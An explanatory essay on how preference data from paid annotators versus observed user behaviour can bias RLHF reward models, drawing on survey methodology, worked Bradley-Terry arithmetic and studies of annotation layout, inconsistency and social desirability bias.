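# Asking annotators or observing users: how the source of preference data biases reward models

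## What is the difference between asking people for preferences and inferring them?

Preference data are records of which outputs of an AI model people prefer. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that the method is appealing because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

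Developers can collect preference data by recruiting people to judge outputs, or they can infer preferences from what users do with an answer, such as copying it or complaining about it. People who are asked may answer carelessly, say what they think will make them look good, or make up an opinion because the form requires one. People using the product have less reason to do any of that, but their behavior gives few clues to their preferences, and those clues also depend on habit, mood and where the buttons are. Errors from either method pass into the reward model's scores and from there into the language model.

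### How a judgement becomes a trained model

The method that later papers treat as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answered another set of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model replaced human judges in this last step, so training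 rewarded answers that matched any mistakes it had learned from the contractors.

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the rule by giving every item a positive strength and setting the chance that a judge picks A over B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing the strength as e^r gives the formula above and lets the score r be any number, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. Two answers with equal scores are each picked half the time. People pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points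 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

For each pair of answers the training loss is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Suppose that many people label the same pair and that a share s of them choose A. Writing d for the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss is

−s log sigmoid(d) − (1 − s) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

and its slope with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − s. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at sigmoid(d) = s, which means that the gap equals log(s / (1 − s)), the log odds of the observed share. Most real pairs get only one label, and the model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs, but the pull is the same. Training draws the scores towards whatever share the labels show, and how the people behind the labels arrived at them makes no difference to the arithmetic.

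Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry rule "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and in *Lecture 8* criticizes the assumptions beneath it more strongly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical 1947 justification for putting preferences on a single scale requires, among other things, that preferences be complete and never circular. Lambert objects that people's preferences drift even while they are labelling, change with the framing of the comparison, and can be circular when the material is complex enough. A single number also has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own taste. Some information is lost even earlier. Anthropic's early labelers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale with no middle position, which forced them to lean one way or the other, and the researchers then kept only the direction for training.

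### Four kinds of signal

Preference data varies in how much people intended to express a judgement. The table sorts the data by whether the developer asked for a judgement and whether the person knew they were making one.

| Signal | Example | Did the developer ask? | Did the person know they were judging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned comparison | A contractor ranks several answers to one prompt | Yes, and paid for the answer | Yes |
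| Volunteered rating | A user clicks thumbs-up | Only by offering the button | Yes |
| Evaluative reply | A user writes that the answer missed the point | No | In part: they were criticising the answer, usually to get a better one |
| Behavioural trace | A user copies an answer, accepts or edits a suggestion, or returns the next day | No | No |

Users can give explicit feedback too, although people often describe annotators as giving explicit feedback and users as giving implicit feedback. A thumbs-up given during ordinary use is explicit because the user has judged the answer and submitted that judgment. Like paid annotators, users who rate answers can reward ones that merely look right. But because users aren't paid to rate, the data includes only those who chose to do so.

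Some interfaces make the distinction between asking and inferring less clear. ChatGPT sometimes shows ordinary users two answers side by side and asks which is better, so it requests a preference from people who were not recruited to give one. Lambert uses one such pair he was shown, with very similar content in both answers, to illustrate how noisy this data can be. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and the companies train on which one the user selects. These preferences are inferred, even though the format resembles a requested comparison, because the user is choosing a picture to keep.

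Replies and behaviour logs can provide evidence of users' preferences without interrupting them to ask. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two large collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS, because asking users directly "can be disruptive". A reply can also convey more than approval or disapproval, since a user who asks for clarification has indicated what was missing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, make a similar argument for clicks, copies and skips, because asking for a rating interrupts users, while behaviour logs accumulate without labelling. They also note that a satisfied reader may copy nothing, so the absence of a copy does not necessarily mean the reader was dissatisfied.

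Preferences can also be inferred from finer traces than clicks, such as mouse movement and gaze. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that includes both as features in a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Both carried more weight in predicting preferences than response length, which is usually the strongest signal in a standard reward model. With these features included, indicators of which language model wrote the response and which user was judging it went unused or made the predictions worse. It is unclear whether a developer could collect gaze data from millions of people at home.

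### Why measure people without asking them?

Social scientists faced this choice long before chatbots existed. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that a labelling task looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of closed answer choices, so the shortcuts known from survey research may well turn up in labels. French and Sutton (2011), in *Methods*, an article for psychologists, describe the more basic problem that people who know they are in a study may not behave as they normally would.

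In their 1966 book *Unobtrusive Measures*, Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest proposed using measures that need no cooperation from the respondent. Such measures do not themselves "contaminate the response", as Araujo and Neijens (2021) put it in *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research*. The book's examples include wear on floors and on the pages of books, which people leave without trying to impress anybody. Webb and colleagues also worried about role selection, meaning that answers become less valid as a person's role in the study diverges from their role outside it. Paid annotation has this problem almost by design. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labelers had not written the customers' prompts they were judging, so a labeler might not interpret a prompt as the customer had intended.

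Being watched can change behaviour a lot, though the size of the effect varies. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) measured the effect in an intensive care unit at a German teaching hospital, where wireless dispensers logged every use of hand sanitiser. On ten mornings, a trained student stood in selected rooms and openly noted whether staff disinfected their hands when the rules required it. Staff complied 70% of the time under observation. By comparing the dispenser logs with those from days without an observer, the researchers estimated that unobserved compliance was about 53%. Dispenser use fell back to its earlier level as soon as the student left. The observer's identity also seemed to matter, since recorded compliance was between 80% and 85% in earlier years, when a well-known hygiene specialist did the counting. The dose staff took each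 time hardly changed, at 2.91 millilitres with the observer present and 2.81 without. This may be because the student recorded only whether staff used the dispenser, but the researchers' simpler explanation is that an extra press takes almost no time.

These data come from one ward over a few weeks, and the 53% is an estimate that uses dispenser counts as a proxy for compliance. Staff also know the approved answer on hand hygiene, while an annotator comparing two poems has no such rule to follow. The parallel is closer when the comparison involves politeness, harm or care over facts, where most people can guess what a good annotator is supposed to prefer.

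Traces that people leave without being observed can still be hard to interpret. Araujo and Neijens note that researchers have counted words such as "my", "mine" and "I" as measures of narcissism, Machiavellianism and self-confidence, which cannot all be right. A "like" on social media may mean that the user likes the message or wants to please the person who posted it. People on social media perform for an audience even though they are not taking part in a study, so Araujo and Neijens treat awareness of a researcher or public as a separate question from participation in research. By that scheme, a thumbs-up is similar to a "like". A copied answer is closer to the worn page and is also ambiguous, since someone may have copied it to use it or to paste it into a complaint about it.

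### Why a bias does more damage than noise

Statisticians call random errors in labels noise, and errors that consistently lean one way bias. A small example shows why noise harms reward models much less than bias does.

If 40% of people would prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt after reading both with care, the correct gap between the longer answer's score and the shorter one's is log(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. The shorter answer should win. But if 30% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer answer without reading, and the other 70% still favour it 40% of the time, its observed share is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. The gap becomes +0.32, and the reward model wrongly ranks the longer answer higher.

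If instead those 30% click at random, half of their clicks land on the longer answer, and the share comes to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. The gap is −0.28, which is smaller than it should be but has the right sign. Random clicking moves the share towards 50% but not past it, even if nearly everyone does it. Picking the longer answer out of habit moves the share towards 100%, and in this example it reverses the ranking once it accounts for just over one label in six.

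Collecting more labels helps with the random clicks but not with the length rule. With random clicks, the wrong answer would come out ahead less than one time in ten with 100 labels, and almost never with 1,000. With the length rule, the right answer would come out ahead about one time in twenty with 100 labels and almost never with 1,000, so a larger data set makes the developer more confident of the mistake.

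The usual quality checks don't help much here either. Two labels drawn at random for this pair would agree 52% of the time if everybody read carefully, and 51% of the time under either the length rule or the random clicks. If every annotator followed the length rule, they would always agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They also sensibly hired other people, who had produced no training data, to judge the finished model, and those people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. But the new judges came from the same vendors, so this check could reveal the quirks of 40 individuals but not a habit that paid labelers share.

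Reinforcement learning then amplifies the differences between scores. Developers usually train the policy to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. With two answers to choose from, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the longer answer by e^(gap/β). If the starting model writes each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained policy would write the longer answer about 2% of the time with the correct gap of −0.41, about 6% with random clicks in the data, and 96% with the length rule. Random clicks therefore change the policy's behaviour only slightly, while the length rule leads it to give nearly every user the answer that most of them like less.

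### Biased against what?

The example assumed that the considered choices of careful readers are the right standard, but someone has to choose that standard. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say what annotators' judgements are for, and distinguishes three possible purposes.

Annotators may simply extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. On this view, annotators are wrong when they depart from what the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule any annotator. Coyne reads InstructGPT this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labelers using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements. If the designers like short answers, the people who picked the longer answer by rule were wrong, and so were the 40% who read carefully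 and liked it better.

Annotators may instead supply evidence, and how a developer should use it depends on what it is about. The right dose of a medicine does not depend on what anyone prefers, so a developer checking whether a model has stated it correctly should look for expertise, and popular opinion matters only to the extent that the people asked tend to be right. Whether a phrase is offensive, however, depends on what a community thinks. In that case the 40% is itself what the developer is trying to measure, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentage rather than reducing it to a majority verdict. It would also be odd to treat disagreement among annotators as a fault when the population they represent disagrees.

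The remaining possibility is that annotators have authority. Their judgements would then bind the developer because of who the annotators are, as a legislature's votes do, and not because the judgements are correct. Coyne thinks this is plausible only if the group is random or representative and the developer has in some sense agreed to be bound. On this account, bias depends mostly on who was chosen as an annotator. It is less clear whether to count the judgements of a lazy annotator who always picks the longer answer. Elections count careless votes, but Coyne requires a judgement to be a reasonable view of the quality in question, and a rule about length might fail that test when the question is about harm.

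Coyne would match the annotator's role to the task: evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, authority for political controversy, and mostly extension for style, since designers have a legitimate say over how their product communicates. Length is presumably a matter of style, so a developer could decide how long answers should be. But an annotator who compares two whole answers gives one label for everything in them, so a preference for length affects the label even if nobody asked about length. Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators and instructions. This costs more and leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other. Coyne replies that a single overall score already weighs them, with weights that nobody chose.

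Few instructions to annotators specify which standards to apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that they could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the standards of their community. Labelers will guess differently, which may explain some of the disagreement that researchers usually attribute to noise. Nobody has yet tested how much of it this explains.

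Coyne writes about annotators, but the distinction also limits what a developer can claim for data from users. Nobody instructed the user who copied an answer, so the copy cannot extend the designers' judgement. It also has little claim to authority, because the people in a log are whoever happened to use the product, and they did not know they were deciding anything. The developer can therefore treat the copy only as evidence. It is fairly direct evidence that one person had a use for one answer, and much weaker evidence that the answer was true or that most people would have preferred it.

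## Does an annotator's answer report a preference the annotator holds?

A reward model learns from each label as though the annotator had looked up an existing preference and reported it. Survey researchers have long doubted that people answer questions that way. Eckman and colleagues draw on an account from survey psychology in which a person must understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine what comes to mind into a judgement, and fit that judgement to one of the available answers. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers goes through the same four steps and can go wrong at any of them.

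### Errors at each step

Annotators may understand the question differently from the developer, or from each other, as Coyne noted of InstructGPT's instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third, so all three could report real preferences and still disagree. Definitions are of limited help because survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click through to definitions, especially when they think they already know the word. Eckman and colleagues point out that three of the questions on InstructGPT's labelling screen had extra information that labelers could see only by clicking or hovering.

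The task also affects what people remember. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment in which two groups rated the harmfulness of items from the same set of 30. One group of 60 annotators worked under a condition meant to draw out their lived experience, and a control group of 44 worked without it. The first group's ratings averaged 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the control group, and the first group also disagreed more about individual items. The control group isn't necessarily right, because people who recall a relevant experience may see a harm that others miss.

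Weighing everything relevant to a judgement takes effort, and many people stop at an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents don't read every option in a tick-all-that-apply list, and people take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Annotators may take even more shortcuts than survey respondents, because they often work until they choose to stop rather than until the questions run out.

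Someone who has reached a judgement still has to express it with the options available. Some people say yes to yes/no questions whatever the content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others pick the same position on the screen every time, or learn which answers trigger follow-up questions and avoid them. People may also change an answer that would embarrass them. And a scale with no middle position, like Anthropic's, forces annotators to choose between responses that seem equally good.

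### Missing opinions and improvised ones

Careful people can also give misleading answers if they had no opinion before they were asked. The classic evidence is Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answers at different times were only weakly related. On one issue, Converse could fit the pattern by assuming that some people held a fixed view and everybody else guessed afresh each time.

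If guessers are equally likely to pick either side, half of them repeat their earlier answer by chance, so there must be twice as many guessers as people who switched. Guessing also explains why answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. Drifting opinions would have moved further in four years, but guesses don't become more random with time. Survey researchers call these guesses non-attitudes.

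Later political scientists thought Converse had overstated the problem. When they combined answers to several questions on related issues, they found much steadier outlooks and concluded that people answered at random less often than his model implied. Much of the switching could come from single questions that measure a real outlook badly. Preference data may have the same problem, because it usually records an annotator's view of each pair with a single click.

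Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued that people often form a preference while answering, even when they care about the outcome. His main evidence is the preference reversal. Offered two gambles, people tend to choose the one with better odds but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. If choosing and pricing both reported a stored preference, they would rank the gambles the same way, a requirement decision theorists call procedure invariance. Wording also matters, since people react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. If the order depends on the method, Slovic asks, how can preferences be defined, and "in what sense do they exist"? This matters to developers because some ask annotators to choose between answers and others ask them to score each one.

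Guesses do limited harm to a reward model, like the random clicks in the earlier example about length. Constructed preferences can also be fairly harmless if different things stand out to different annotators. Someone who would choose A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry rule represents as a reward gap of about 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. But annotators on one project usually see the same instructions and buttons, and whatever these make salient pushes all the labels in the same direction, as the length rule did.

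### Changing the screen changes the labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task can push annotators' answers in the same direction. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdworking site, to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 English-language tweets. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions of the task, and every tweet received three annotations in each version.

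| Version | How annotators answered | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

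The share labeled hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%, even though the tweets and definitions were the same throughout. The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both categories together may also have made them think more about the difference. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and they wish they had included a version with the buttons in the opposite order.

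They then trained classifiers on the labels from each version by adapting BERT, a language model often used to sort text, and tested them on other tweets labelled under all five versions. On offensive language, the models trained on version A reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, and the others reached 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, the range was 68.1% to 70.4%. The models also differed in which tweets they labelled offensive. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, models trained on versions B to E scored 0.86 or more with each other but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the version A model.

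So the layout affected the trained models, but not by much. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others, though one would expect them to if each had mainly learned the labeling habits its screen encouraged. Eckman and colleagues later cited the experiment as a sign that separate screens give better data. Kern and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that no version was clearly superior, since hate speech labels have no agreed right answer to check against.

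The order of items also affects answers. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three data sets that the label or rating of one item affected the next, sometimes making the two more alike and sometimes less. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that followed several highly subjective ones. Beck (2025), in the dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that annotators in the hate speech task gradually became less likely to mark a tweet as hateful or offensive as they worked through the set. The effect was small, and the design could not show whether tiredness, practice or contrast with earlier tweets caused it.

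In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 annotators to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had written them all and planted errors in some. Half the annotators only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, and the rest also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference either. Annotators who had expressed distrust of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it. If a little extra effort and general attitudes can change answers about numbers in a table, they could plausibly change answers about which chatbot reply is better, where nobody can look up the answer.

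### Asking the same person again

Converse asked people the same question twice. Few preference data sets allow this, because an annotator rarely sees an item again, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close. PRISM contains people's conversations with several language models, with a score out of 100 for each reply. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, also out of 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that one person had rated, using a model that turns sentences into numbers to compare their meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

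By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, the researchers then kept only the inconsistent cases where the prompt, the reply and the model were identical, which left 44. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. In one of these, an annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those, a person scored a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because a reader might find it balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes in the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last looked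 like a real but unsettled opinion.

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the researchers compared annotators' scores on three pairs of prompts that they considered to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

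They also looked at how inconsistency affects verdicts about harm. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts in simulated panels of five annotators. They conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness, which averaging over more annotators would not remove.

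### How much of the evidence holds up

The share of inconsistent pairs overstates the problem in both data sets. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have had good reason to score the replies differently. However, a robustness check in the paper's appendix counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, compared with 683 in the main analysis, and finds 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM shows people replies from several models to the same message, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different replies to one prompt. The median annotator's 56% is much closer to this 55% than to the main analysis's 20%, and may well come from the larger pool.

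In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs were meant to receive different ratings. For example, a question about gaining the trust of children under 12 should score higher than the same question about teenagers. In about 106 comparisons, annotators rated the prompts more than 15 points apart in the expected direction. The researchers' later analysis counts these comparisons as consistent, but they make up 44% of the 240 pairs in the headline count of inconsistencies.

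One researcher judged the prompts in each of the three pairs to be equivalent. One pair asks how to reverse-engineer an app. The first version mentions finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps. By the researchers' own criteria, a safety-minded framing should lower a harm rating, so an annotator could reasonably score the two differently. On this pair, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but in both directions, and the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). On the reactor pair, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The changes therefore look like noise on the app pair and bias on the reactor pair. The reactor result is the clearest sign in the paper that wording can shift the ratings of a whole group of annotators, although it comes from a single pair.

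The 44 PRISM cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The greeting with three scores would also account for three of the 25 non-attitudes, because three ratings make three pairs. The sorting is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their categories, but they classified a case that way largely because they thought nobody could have a preference about such content. PRISM participants also scored several replies to a message side by side, so a plain greeting might get a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a clumsy one.

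The claim of bias depends on the inconsistency score, which compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary in random groups of prompts. It doesn't measure whether annotators would give the same prompt the same rating twice. But prompts on one theme can differ a lot. Suppose one annotator gives 95 to everything that mentions children, while another gives 20 to a question about school records and 95 to one about grooming. The second annotator gets the worse consistency score, and the first has the higher average harm rating. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from annotators who judge by topic. The score also varied more between themes than between annotators, which suggests that removing annotators may not be the right fix.

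The effect is smaller than it first appears. A 13.2-point difference between two halves means that dropping one half moves the average by about 6.6 points. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the consistent half votes and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts. Any half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, and the simulation doesn't include a randomly chosen half for comparison.

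Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the subjective sorting and the small number of prompt pairs. They did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better one.

### Inattention, or ordinary noise?

A simpler explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content in ways carelessness alone would not explain. That may be true of the reactor prompts, but it is less convincing for the greetings. When someone gave a middling score to a reply that just repeated the prompt, they blamed inattention because the reply was obviously bad, but they counted a careless low score for an obviously good reply as a non-attitude. Nobody can tell from the scores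 alone whether an annotator had no opinion or wasn't paying attention.

Whether an annotator was inattentive or had no preference may make little difference to a reward model, since neither kind of answer carries information about the reply, but it affects how to fix the problem. Better pay, shorter sessions or stricter screening might reduce inattention, but they can't give an annotator an opinion about a greeting.

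Other researchers would accept the inconsistencies and model them. A developer can extend the Bradley-Terry rule with a reliability parameter for each annotator, or with a term for items that people find hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different failures need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but may be able to use an answer that depends on framing, provided the framing stays fixed. They add that a noise model works poorly when errors lean in one direction.

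The objection is strong for pure guesses, because a reliability parameter can learn to give a guesser's labels little weight, but it is weaker for effects that all annotators share. If one wording makes every annotator more lenient, nothing in the labels distinguishes that leniency from a real preference, and a richer model fitted to the same labels would count it as one. To detect the effect, the developer needs new data collected with varied wording. This point doesn't depend on the disputed harm figures, since Kern and colleagues found the same kind of shared shift by changing the screen.

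### Checks that developers can run

Survey methodologists have dealt with these problems for decades, and most of their remedies would fit into a labelling task. They detect different things.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same item again later | Guessing and careless answers | Why the answer changed; any stable bias |
| Reword some questions without changing their meaning | Answers that depend on wording | Effects common to both wordings |
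| Randomise the order of items, and which answer comes first | Order effects, and habits such as always picking the first answer | Effects of the instructions or layout |
| Offer "no preference" or "can't judge" | Items that annotators know they cannot judge | People who don't realise they are guessing |
| Interview annotators while testing the instructions | Different readings of words such as "helpful" | Habits that annotators are unaware of or won't admit |

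Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't simply remember their answer. In their example this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. By Converse's arithmetic, if annotators change their answers only because they are guessing at random between two options, one who changes 10% of their choices is guessing on about 20%. But Ghafouri and colleagues propose only 15 to 20 repeated items per person, so the estimate is rough. Someone who changes 10% of their answers in the long run would still change four or more out of 20 about one time in eight, so a developer who excluded everyone who changed four or more would lose some fairly reliable annotators.

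Random ordering also limits the damage from order effects. Eckman and colleagues note that it doesn't remove these effects but stops a single order from affecting everybody in the same way, which turns a bias into noise. Kern and colleagues recommend randomising the task design too, so that a data set doesn't depend on one screen. Randomising conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item the model would learn most from.

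The evidence for a "no preference" option is mixed. In opinion surveys, offering "I don't know" can change the results dramatically, and forcing an answer may lead people to report opinions they don't hold. Some survey researchers object that the option gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. When Beck and colleagues offered "don't know" to half the labelers in an early version of the hate speech task, fewer than 3% chose it and the distribution of labels didn't change. So the option seems to do little harm, but it may not identify many guessers. It could still help locate difficult material. In another study that Eckman and colleagues describe, labelers marked themselves uncertain more often on some genres of text, and the trained model also performed poorly on those genres.

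Testing the instructions takes more work. Survey organisations may spend months interviewing people about how they understand each question, then run a small pilot before the survey. Ghafouri and colleagues would interview 10 to 20 annotators only for important data sets. The full set of checks they propose for those data sets also repeats 20% to 30% of the items after a week or two, and adds at least half to the cost. Without interviews or comparisons between groups, a developer would probably not notice that annotators had read "helpful" in different ways, because each annotator could still answer consistently.

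Consistency checks can also miss other biases. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would give the same label on every repeat, under any wording and in any order, and would never need the "no preference" button.

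## Do annotators give the answers that look good?

An annotator who always picks the reply a sensible person is supposed to prefer would also pass the consistency checks, whatever they privately thought. Survey researchers call the tendency to give answers that others would approve of social desirability bias. Slides on survey error from the National Academies give the standard examples of people overreporting voting and exercise and underreporting smoking, drug use and binge drinking. The equivalent in a preference task would be an annotator who enjoyed the reply praising a business plan but picked the one that pointed out the plan's flaws.

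### Impressing others and fooling oneself

Psychologists first studied the bias as a nuisance in personality tests. Allen Edwards built an early scale for it from a clinical questionnaire about symptoms, so healthy students who truthfully denied sleeping badly scored as though they were trying to look good. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, avoided this problem by collecting statements about behaviour that people admire but rarely achieve. Someone who marks "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true, or "I like to gossip at times" as false, is probably giving a flattering account. Crowne and Marlowe began with 50 items, kept the 47 for which at least nine of ten judges agreed on the flattering answer, and cut these to 33 after testing them on 76 students. The flattering answer is "true" for 18 items and "false" for 15,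 so a habit of saying yes doesn't produce an extreme score. When 31 students retook the test a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.89.

Crowne and Marlowe treated a high score as a sign that a person needs approval. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that in later experiments high scorers were also more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade. If personality explains most of the bias, some annotators will lean towards the approved answer on any project, and a developer could try to screen them out. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan's review of the survey evidence, *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), put more weight on circumstances. It concluded that misreporting is common but largely situational, depending on the survey's design and on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. Circumstances are the bigger worry for a reward model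 because everyone on a project works under the same ones.

Delroy Paulhus divided the bias into impression management, in which people knowingly shape their answers for an audience, and self-deception, in which they believe their own flattering account. He tested the division on 511 undergraduates in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), partly by comparing their anonymous and public answers. Scores rose most in public on the scales that best captured impression management. Paulhus recommended that researchers correct personality reports for impression management but not for self-deception. The Paulhus Lab later divided each part again, by whether people exaggerate their competence or their kindness and good conduct. Tests have only partly supported this four-way scheme, and some found no clear division between deliberate and unconscious distortion.

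This distinction matters for annotation even if it is blurry. Suppose someone prefers the reply that praises their business plan but labels the critical one as better because their client will see the label. Hiding the label from the client might fix this. Someone else may sincerely believe that they value criticism, and would give the same label if nobody else could see it. Whether that second label is an error depends on what the developer wants from annotators, because it reasonably records the person's considered view but may poorly predict which assistant they would use again.

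### Guessing what the researcher wants

A demand effect occurs when people work out what a study is for and give the answers they think the researcher wants. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne named the cues that let them guess "demand characteristics". Demand effects can push answers in a different direction from the desire for social approval. If the instructions praise brevity and an annotator must choose between a curt reply and a courteous one, someone who wants to please the client would pick the curt reply, while someone who wants to seem nice would pick the courteous one.

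The two motives often lead to the same answer. Most people already admire the qualities that InstructGPT's instructions asked for, so nobody could tell from the labels which motive was at work. Guessing what the designers want is the annotators' job if they are there to extend the designers' judgement, in Coyne's sense. It becomes a bias when the developer treats the labels as evidence of what the public prefers.

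### When no interviewer is listening

The best evidence that people change their answers for an audience comes from surveys that put the same questions to people in different ways. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. They asked about creditable and embarrassing facts from the graduates' time at university, then checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates disclosed more sensitive information and answered more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated system in between. Without the records, a higher rate of admissions on the web could have meant only that different people had agreed to take part.

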